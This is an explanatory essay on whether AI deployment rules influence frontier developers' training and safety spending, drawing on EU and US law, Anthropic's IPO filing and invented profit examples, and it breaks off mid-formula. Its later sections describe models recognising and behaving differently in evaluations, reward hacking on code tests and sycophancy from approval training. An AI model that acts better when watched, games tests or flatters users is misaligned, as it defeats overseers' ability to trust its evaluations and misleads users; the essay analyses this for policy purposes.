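# Whether deployment rules can shape AI development when investment rewards capability

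## What is a deployment rule, and why might it fail to reach development?

A deployment rule is a legal or voluntary condition on releasing or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system, not on training it. Training is the process by which an AI model, a very large computer program, gains its abilities from data instead of from instructions that programmers write. Many AI laws work mainly through deployment rules. They leave developers fairly free in what they build, and impose duties when a developer releases the product to customers or when someone puts it to a sensitive use.

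Frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) make their largest decisions well before anyone outside sees a new model. They choose its size, the abilities to aim for and how much effort to put into addressing its dangers. A regulator that acts only at release therefore relies on developers to anticipate its rules when making these decisions.

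Capability spending is the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses to make models able to do more, and safety spending is what it uses to make them less likely to cause harm. The two can overlap, since a model that follows instructions more exactly is a better product and, in many situations, a safer one. A deployment rule reaches development if it changes what a developer spends on capability or safety, or which models it trains.

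### The life of a model

A new model starts as research. Staff test designs and data mixtures on small models, and the company pays salaries and computing bills with nothing yet to sell.

The next step is pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of text, images or other data. The developer has to plan the run and reserve computers for it in advance, so it commits much of the money before the run begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's legal life cycle at pretraining and treat everything the same company later does to the model as part of the same cycle.

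In later training, the developer makes the raw model usable by teaching it to answer questions, write software, and refuse certain requests. Much of the visible safety work happens at this stage, alongside testing. The developer is still spending money on the model rather than earning it.

Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, including for research on its successors. It can begin before any outsider has access. The company first benefits from the model at this stage, through saved staff time and faster research rather than payments from customers.

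Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, by sale, subscription or publication. A developer may start with a limited release to chosen testers or customers, which brings in modest income at most, then move to a general release, when subscriptions and usage fees start to repay the earlier spending. European law has a narrower term, "placing on the market", for the first time a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the European Union (EU) in the course of business. This includes free downloads as well as paid subscriptions.

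In the last stage, other companies build the model into products such as hiring software or a customer-service line. These companies charge their customers and pay the developer for each use. Some of the developer's income, together with new investment, funds the research that begins the next model.

### Rules by the stage they bind

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, contains examples of most kinds of rule, including a mild training condition. Before a large pretraining run, the developer should estimate how much computation the model will take. If it will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks, which can mean before training ends. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has enforced it, with fines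 available, since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

After notification, the developer does not have to wait for permission, but its model is classed as having "systemic risk" and the developer must assess and reduce the dangers. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but not by pointing to safeguards, which the European Commission counts only toward fulfilling the duties. The duties therefore depend on computing power and capability, and extra safety spending does not remove them.

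The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the United States in June 2026, would go much further. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It is not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November, and that her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

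The next kind of rule requires tests before release. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Assessment continues throughout the model's life and is more thorough before key decisions, which plainly include general release. The developer conducts and documents the tests.

In the United States, government testing of AI models remains voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November that would make review compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review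 a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. The bill is in committee, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress in early December on what a final law should contain.

A government can also restrict who can use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The suspension has since ended.

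Limits on particular uses forbid or regulate something people do with a general model, without restricting the model itself. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act's more elaborate duties for "high-risk" uses will apply to fields such as recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028.

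A recall happens after a model has been released. Under Article 93 of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. The provision is in force, but enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A recall is also harder to carry out than to order once people have downloaded a model, because the copies are on their own machines.

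### How a late rule could change an early decision

The ban on fake intimate images shows why a developer might not prevent some harms unless required to. Suppose a man pays for an app that turns an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a nude. He and the seller both benefit, but the colleague, who had no part in the sale, is harmed. This is an external harm, meaning that it falls on someone who is neither the developer nor a customer, so the price does not reflect it. A company that pays to prevent such harm may earn no extra income from doing so.

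A condition on release can influence development because investors fund training in the expectation of later sales. In an invented example, a developer is considering a model that would cost $1,000 million to train and earn $1,500 million from release, after running costs. Without any rule, it expects to gain $500 million. If a regulator will test the finished model and there is a 40% chance that it will refuse release, expected income falls to $900 million (60% of $1,500 million), and the project loses $100 million on average. If the chance of refusal is 20%, expected income is $1,200 million, and the project gains $200 million on average. The developer therefore has a reason, before training, to care how the model will do in the test.

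European law already contains a rule on sale that can reach back into development. The ban on fake intimate images covers systems built to make them and can also cover general image tools. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company may not sell a general tool if its design, training or functions make the forbidden images a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, list measures that can count as safeguards. These include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but also filtering output and detecting abuse, which a company can add to a finished model. A rule on sale may therefore lead companies to spend on safety without changing pretraining much.

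The effect also depends on how often a rule would stop a release. In 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. That threshold might be right for such a drastic power. But if the invented developer put its chance of refusal at 1%, its expected income would drop by only $15 million, and the rule would give it little reason to redesign anything.

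Once the invented developer has spent its $1,000 million on training, a new rule can only affect what the company does with the model it has. To influence the decision to fund that training, the rule must be predictable when investors commit their money, but legislators can change the dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A developer that had prepared early for those duties would have gained less from doing so than it expected.

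A deployment rule may also fail to affect development because a company can benefit financially from a model without releasing it. Suppose the hypothetical model would save its developer $300 million through internal use, whether or not the regulator allows its release. The project with a 40% chance of refusal then goes from an expected loss of $100 million to an expected gain of $200 million, so the company still trains the model. Anthropic (2026), in the policy framework behind its draft bill, proposes that developers report on substantially riskier models that they run internally, but the remedies it lists for violations are fines for deployment, bans on further deployment and restrictions on models already deployed.

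Some harm can also occur before a release rule applies. A thief can steal a model that its developer never meant to release, and a model under test can break out of the test environment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets Article 2(8) of the AI Act as excluding research and training before any deployment, internal or external, so the law may offer little protection at that stage.

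Views on policy divide roughly three ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to the view that release rules are enough. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* notes that he thinks more aggressive regulation may become necessary. David Janků argues in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* that testing before deployment is insufficient and that states must act before dangerous systems exist. Obernolte's bill would put part of this view into law by extending emergency powers to training and internal use. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, warns in a paper on state and local rules that the long-run harm of overly prescriptive AI regulation is the useful products and innovations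 that never appear.

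## What are frontier developers paid for, and how does that shape their systems?

A release rule affects a developer mainly through the income from release, so its effect depends on what customers pay for. The fullest public account of that income is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing contains a prospectus, which describes the company's finances and the risks to its business. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are more trustworthy than marketing. Its warnings are harder to interpret because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

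Anthropic's finances may not be typical. Its customers are mostly businesses, while OpenAI has a very large consumer product, ChatGPT, and has postponed its own share sale until 2027.

### How Anthropic earns its money

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to an updated filing of 2 November reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

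Most of this money comes from businesses that pay according to use. Anthropic measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. The company calls this arrangement "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Individuals can buy monthly subscriptions, which also help win business customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says Anthropic expects people who like using Claude on their own to press for it at work.

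Anthropic's existing customers now spend about nine times what they did a year earlier, even counting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic has good reason to build what large companies want.

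Anthropic credited new models with driving customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to a draft of its prospectus that Wang and Soni reported on for Reuters in September. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In other words, it expects to be working on the next model while the current one is still bringing in revenue, and each model has a limited time to repay its cost.

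That makes delay expensive. In the invented example from the previous section, a developer spends $1,000 million on a model and earns $1,500 million from releasing it. Suppose the income arrives evenly over 15 months, after which a newer model takes over. A review that delays release by three months, but doesn't delay the newer model, costs the developer $300 million. Its expected gain falls from $500 million to $200 million, even though the regulator eventually approves the model. The developer could respond by making the model easier to approve or by lobbying for a shorter review.

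Anthropic's third-quarter results offer some evidence that customers respond quickly to model quality. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to several Claude models that users disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI, though he notes claims that demand is seasonal. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, and 47% in three months is still very fast growth. But if he is right, a developer that falls behind in capability can lose sales within months.

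### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Developers need computing power to train models and to run them for customers, and they often have to book it years ahead. Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on it differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because the totals cover different things.

Bloomberg's figure of $417 billion, the lowest of the main figures, covers agreements Anthropic has made since the end of 2025, which last between one and 20 years (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, as The New Republic reports. The New York Times reached a total of up to $807 billion by including arrangements whose final cost depends on conditions, such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The Indian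 Express notes that Anthropic may therefore spend less.

Anthropic's own total in the November update is higher still, at about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including some that the company signed after 30 September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. The payments run as far as 2045. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

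Anthropic can afford the first year of payments. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* estimates that the share sale brought it another $79.4 billion. The later years depend on growth. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, and revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover the payments, before salaries and other costs.

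Anthropic is at risk because its income varies with use while much of its computing bill does not. Amodei said early in 2026 that a company that misjudged its growth by one year could go bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times. Booking too little computing power is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity it had booked years ahead, as Rijo explains.

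These contracts could weaken a release rule. In the invented example, a 40% chance of refusal turned the project into an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer had reason to cancel it. Now suppose that $800 million of the training cost is for computers the developer has already agreed to rent. If it can't use them for anything else, it would lose $800 million by cancelling the project, but only $100 million on average by training the model and hoping for approval.

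A real developer would have other uses for the computers, such as running its existing models for more customers, so training costs it whatever those customers would have paid. Even so, starting another model costs less for a developer that already has a lot of computing power under contract than for one that has to rent it all. Developers therefore need a predictable rule when they sign these contracts, which may be years before they design the model.

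### How much goes to safety

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus. It described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. But Wang and Soni report a figure that Anthropic published separately in September. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

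This is a share of research computing, so it excludes the computing that runs Claude for customers. It also excludes salaries, which could be a large part of the cost of safety research if that work needs more thought and less computing than training. The figure covers only one week, which may be unusual, particularly if a large training run was under way.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile. If all of that had gone to research, and if the July week was typical, safety would have received about $1.1 billion. That is a rough upper limit, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers. Its revenue over the same months was $33.24 billion.

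OpenAI's best-known figure is harder to interpret. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, over the following four years. The team was to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge excluded any computing power OpenAI bought later, and it does not show how much the team received. The two companies may also differ in what they count as safety spending, which can overlap with capability spending. These percentages therefore do not show which company takes safety more seriously.

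Some of the largest costs of safety may not appear in such percentages. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like this can cost a company months of sales without using any computing power for safety research. thezvi nevertheless argues that Anthropic plays down in the prospectus both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. It may do so because a company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business.

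### Why coding and long tasks pay

Anthropic trained its models for programming early on, and Daily Sabah credits this with bringing it a steady stream of business customers. The clearest example is Claude Code, a tool programmers use to have Claude write and change software. Anthropic (2025) announced in September that Claude Code, fully launched in May, was already bringing in more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

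This work is so lucrative partly because developers charge by the token. If a programmer asks a chatbot how to sort a list, the model reads a sentence and writes a few lines. If she asks it to find and fix a fault in a payment system, it may read dozens of files, change several, run tests, check the error messages and try again. It processes tokens at every step, so the second request can bring in far more money than the first. A system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision is called an agent.

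Customers will pay for longer tasks because they compare the price with the cost of employing someone. A company might pay a few cents for an answer and many dollars for finished work that would have taken an employee all day. Anthropic encourages investors to make a similar comparison. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of what the world's knowledge work was worth in 2025.

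Programming also suits the way developers train models. A computer can check within seconds whether code passes a set of tests, so a developer can give a model millions of attempts and reward the successful ones without paying a person to read each answer. A model can learn to pass the tests without solving the intended problem, but a similar check for good medical advice or sound judgement is much harder to build.

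Frontier developers are among the heaviest users of their own programming tools. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. An improvement that customers would pay for may therefore also speed up work on the next model.

Customers will reward this only up to a point. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* explains that businesses took up Claude Code because it could handle work with many steps, but that costs rise quickly if they don't manage their token use, and some have already pulled back. Willison (2026) repeats an Axios story about a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set limits for its staff. The story rests on one anonymous consultant, so it may be exaggerated. Still, a customer with an unexpectedly large bill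 has good reason to look for a model that does the same work with fewer tokens, so developers are paid for finished work as well as for volume.

Agents are valuable because they can work without close supervision, but this can also make them dangerous. A person who reads every answer can stop a mistake before it does harm, while an agent that works for hours may act many times before anyone checks. Anthropic warned investors that systems with less human oversight could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wanted shareholders to fund a competition to build more independent systems, even though it admitted that its safety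 work might not keep up.

Security research is another field in which customers pay for a dangerous ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes some of Anthropic's recent growth to its Mythos model, which found more than 10,000 flaws in major operating systems that were unknown to their makers. Companies that run these operating systems want to find the flaws so they can repair them, but criminals would also pay for the list.

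### How approval from users produced a flattering model

Developers also learn directly from their users, which can shape a model in ways nobody intended. In a common training method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. This has made models much more polite and useful. But people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed their mistaken belief over a correct one.

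OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. It also reinforced people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had made several changes at once, each of which had looked helpful on its own. One added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

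Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

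OpenAI treated approval as a sign of usefulness. In this case that was misleading, and it led to flattery, which the company was not selling and no customer had asked for. This error is probably more likely in personal conversation than in programming. A programmer will usually find out that code is bad when it fails, but someone who is told that a foolish business plan is brilliant may be satisfied and give the answer a thumbs-up.

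The episode can also support a more hopeful view of the market. OpenAI reversed the update within three days, without a regulator's order, because users saw the fault and complained. A legal duty to test before release might not have prevented the problem, since OpenAI's tests did not measure what went wrong. The quick correction depended, though, on the fault being obvious to users.

### The safety that customers buy

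Amodei has long argued that safety is good for business. He told Fortune that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure systems, though it called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

Developers have commercial reasons to make their systems safe. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts needs to know that the agent will follow instructions, keep customers' data private, and resist fraudsters who hide false instructions in emails. If the agent fails, the bank loses money and can take its business elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances.

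Many companies also want a model to refuse some requests. A retailer does not want its customer-service assistant to produce insults or help someone commit fraud, because the assistant carries the retailer's name. The retailer's interests partly overlap with the public's, since refusals that protect the retailer from embarrassment may also protect other people.

Evidence from buyers supports the argument only weakly. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* mentions recent surveys in which businesses reported persistent trouble with reliability and security. The surveys show that buyers care about these qualities, but not how much more they would pay for them.

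Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't show whether customers are paying for safety or capability, because the company has both a reputation for safety and some of the best programming models. A better test would be what customers do when a rival offers a more capable model but has a weaker reputation for safety. If thezvi is right about the third quarter, Anthropic's growth suffered when its models were less impressive in practice. Anthropic still had its reputation for safety then, so that reputation was evidently not enough to keep sales growing at the earlier pace.

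One very large buyer, the US government, has penalised Anthropic for a restriction. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over its limits on military use of its technology, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic sued and won in one court, while a judge in a narrower case sided with the government, and both sides are appealing. People disagree about whether the limits were wise, but the case gives developers reason to expect that some customers will object to restrictions built into a product.

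The market seems to reward safety when buyers would be harmed without it and can tell whether a system has it. A release rule that requires only this kind of safety would add little to what large customers already demand.

### Harm that no customer pays to prevent

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets worldwide. A few of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit. The attackers were the users, and the product worked for them, so satisfying customers does not prevent this kind of harm to outsiders.

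Suppose the developer in the invented example can spend $40 million making its model more reliable, and customers will pay $60 million more for the result. Its expected gain would rise from $500 million to $520 million, so it would want to do the work.

Now suppose the developer could instead spend $40 million on a safeguard against an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. The safeguard would reduce the chance of the accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, preventing $100 million of expected harm, so its benefit to society would far exceed its cost. But if customers will not pay extra for the safeguard and the developer would not have to compensate the victims, the developer's gain falls to $460 million.

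Customers are also badly placed to judge this kind of protection. A business can find out within weeks how often an agent makes mistakes in the work it is given, but it cannot distinguish a model with a 2 in 1,000 chance of disaster from one with a 1 in 1,000 chance, because it will almost certainly see no disaster from either. Even the developer may struggle to assess the risk. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to assess, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release.

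Developers do have some selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe. It would destroy the responsible company's reputation and could bring lawsuits and severe new laws. But it would hurt other developers too. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could harm the whole industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation, Boston 25 News reports. A careful developer therefore pays in full for its own precautions, but shares the benefit with its rivals and remains exposed to their mistakes.

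A company may also choose to spend more on safety than its customers would reward. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public good. Its founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects four of its seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure.

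These arrangements give Anthropic's leaders more freedom to keep that promise than most chief executives have. But they do not reduce what the company owes its computing suppliers or bind any other developer, whereas a release rule could apply to all developers. If a regulator refused to approve the hypothetical model without the $40 million safeguard, the developer would have a strong commercial reason to pay for it, because $1,500 million of income would be at stake.

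## When does a condition on release make a developer spend more on safety?

If a regulator will refuse to approve a model without a particular safeguard, the developer has an obvious reason to pay for it. But most safety work only makes a model more likely to pass a test, so the developer has to weigh the cost of the work against the improved chance of passing.

A larger hypothetical model than the one in the earlier sections would bring in $10 billion from release, after running costs but before training costs. This is its release-dependent profit, the part of a model's expected profit that the developer loses if it is not allowed to release the model. As designed, the model has a 50% chance of passing the regulator's safety test. Spending another $1 billion on safety work would raise that chance to 80%.

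To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the developer, rather than the companies that build on its model, has to pass the test. We also assume that the developer has no rivals and gains nothing from using the model internally.

### The basic condition

Without the extra work, the developer can expect 50% of $10 billion, or $5 billion. With the work, it can expect 80% of $10 billion minus the $1 billion cost, or $7 billion, so it does the work. In general, extra safety work pays if

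(rise in the chance of passing) × (release-dependent profit) > (cost of the work).

Here the left side is 30% of $10 billion, or $3 billion, and the right side is $1 billion.

The same work would not be worth its cost for a model that brought in only $2 billion, because 30% of that is $600 million. A release rule therefore has the most influence over the models that sell best, which may not be the most dangerous. A model specialised in biology could have few customers and still help someone make a weapon.

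The chance of refusal also limits what a developer will spend on safety. If the $10 billion model already had a 95% chance of passing, safety work that made approval certain would be worth only $500 million to the developer, however much harm it would prevent.

The developer acts on its own estimate of these chances, which may be wrong. Suppose its staff believe the unimproved model has a 75% chance of passing, when the true chance is 50%. They will value the safety work at $500 million instead of $3 billion and decline to do it. A regulator can reduce such mistakes by announcing early what it will test for and how well a model must do to pass.

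The condition also assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit. A company with large computing bills it cannot cancel might pay more than $3 billion to avoid a 50% chance of earning nothing.

### How much developers invest, and in what

The test makes the developer do the safety work, but it also lowers the expected profit, before training costs, from $10 billion to $7 billion. If training costs $8 billion, investors will no longer fund the project.

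A release rule can therefore change the amount of money that goes into training AI models, the direction of that investment (what developers spend it on, such as safety work or a less risky design), or both. The table compares four cases for the same model and the same $1 billion of safety work.

| Case | Chance of passing without the work | Chance of passing with the work | Value of the work to the developer | Best expected profit, before training costs |
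|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 100% | $0 | $10 billion |
| Running example | 50% | 80% | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Safe and unsafe models pass equally often | 90% | 90% | $0 | $9 billion |
| Only safe models pass | 0% | 100% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

In each of the last two cases, the rule reduces the developer's expected profit by $1 billion and so discourages investment equally. When only safe models pass, the developer spends the $1 billion on making its model safer. But if safe and unsafe models pass equally often, the developer does no extra safety work, and the $1 billion is its expected loss from an arbitrary refusal.

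A rule can also change which model a developer builds. Suppose the developer could spend the same money training a less ambitious model that would bring in $8 billion and have a 95% chance of passing the test from the running example without extra work. With no rule, the developer prefers the $10 billion model. With the test, the less ambitious model has an expected profit of $7.6 billion, compared with $7 billion for the other, so the developer builds the less ambitious one.

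A rule targets dangerous projects only if dangerous models are more likely to be refused release. If every model faces the same chance of refusal, investors drop the projects that were barely profitable, which could include a harmless translation tool. Some people would still welcome any fall in AI investment, because they think the technology is advancing too fast.

### What delay costs

Safety work can also delay a release, which is costly if a better model will soon replace this one. Suppose the $10 billion arrives evenly over the model's lead (the time until a better model replaces it), and the safety work takes two months that the developer cannot make up later.

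With a lead of 20 months, the developer loses a tenth of its sales by doing the safety work. It still does the work, because its expected profit is $6.2 billion with it and $5 billion without it. With a lead of six months, it would lose a third of its sales and its expected profit with the work would fall to about $4.3 billion, so it does better by submitting the less safe model. The break-even point is a lead of eight months.

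A review that delays every model equally reduces investment without rewarding safety. But a regulator could reward safety with faster reviews, for example by taking one month to review a model with strong evidence of safety and four months to review any other. For a model that eventually passes, saving three months would be worth $1.5 billion to a developer with a 20-month lead and $3 billion to one with a ten-month lead. A short lead makes developers reluctant to do slow safety work, but it also makes them willing to pay more for quick approval.

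### What makes a test informative

The test in a release rule improves safety only if safer models pass it clearly more often than unsafe ones. A test can fail to separate them because it measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI's evaluations of a GPT-4o update that flattered users looked good because none of them measured flattery.

A test can also be too short. Suppose a model passes only if it completes every task without a dangerous error, and it makes such an error once in 1,000 tasks. It will pass a 100-task test about 90% of the time. If $1 billion of safety work cuts its error rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, it will pass about 99% of the time. That increase of about 8.5 percentage points is worth about $850 million to the developer, which is less than the work costs.

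With 1,000 tasks, the unimproved model passes about 37% of the time and the safer one about 90%, so the same work is now worth more than $5 billion. A regulator that pays for longer tests may therefore get much more safety work from developers without making the law stricter.

A developer can also train its model specifically to pass the regulator's test. Suppose it could spend $100 million on practice tasks that resemble the regulator's, raising the chance of passing from 50% to 80% without making the model safer in ordinary use. The developer would be $900 million better off than if it did the real safety work, so a purely commercial developer would choose the practice tasks. To prevent this, the regulator can announce the dangers it will test for but keep the tasks secret and change them often.

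Secrecy may not be enough if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it questions designed to reveal whether it thought each record came from a test.

The researchers gave each model a score that is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

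Developers don't have to intend this. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the rate at which the model stated that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about being assessed after training aimed only at capability.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. This shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. The same paper reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on what reasoning models do when they say they are being tested.

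*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. A regulator would most want to know whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test than it would with customers.

If the model can recognise the test, the incentive in the running example can disappear. Suppose the unimproved model behaves well whenever it recognises the test, which raises its chance of passing from 50% to 75%. The safer model, which behaves the same everywhere, still passes 80% of the time. The safety work now adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of passing, which makes it worth $500 million, too little for the developer to keep doing it. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions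 have no real consequences, so a model that is safe in ordinary use could fail.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims and behaviour are what its developer intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A release rule has to cover cases like this, where testers reach no conclusion. If the developer may release the model anyway, it loses nothing by building models that are hard to test. Requiring it to wait gives it a reason to build models that testers can assess. Requiring a wait seems better to me for dangerous abilities, though it could delay safe models for as long as the science of testing is immature.

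### Trial releases and two-stage approval

Some of a model's dangers become apparent only when people use it. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how a regulator should act when nobody knows how harmful a model will be and its developer is more optimistic than everyone else.

The mathematical model has two periods, the short run and the long run. One developer has already built an AI system and can sell it to everyone, to a limited group or to nobody. Each user gains something from the system, and the developer sets a price that captures that gain. Each user also imposes some harm on the whole population. A limited trial release may reveal how large the harm is. A larger trial is more likely to reveal this, but exposes people to more harm in the meantime.

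Leaving aside harm to the users themselves, society should want an immediate full release only if

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *h*,

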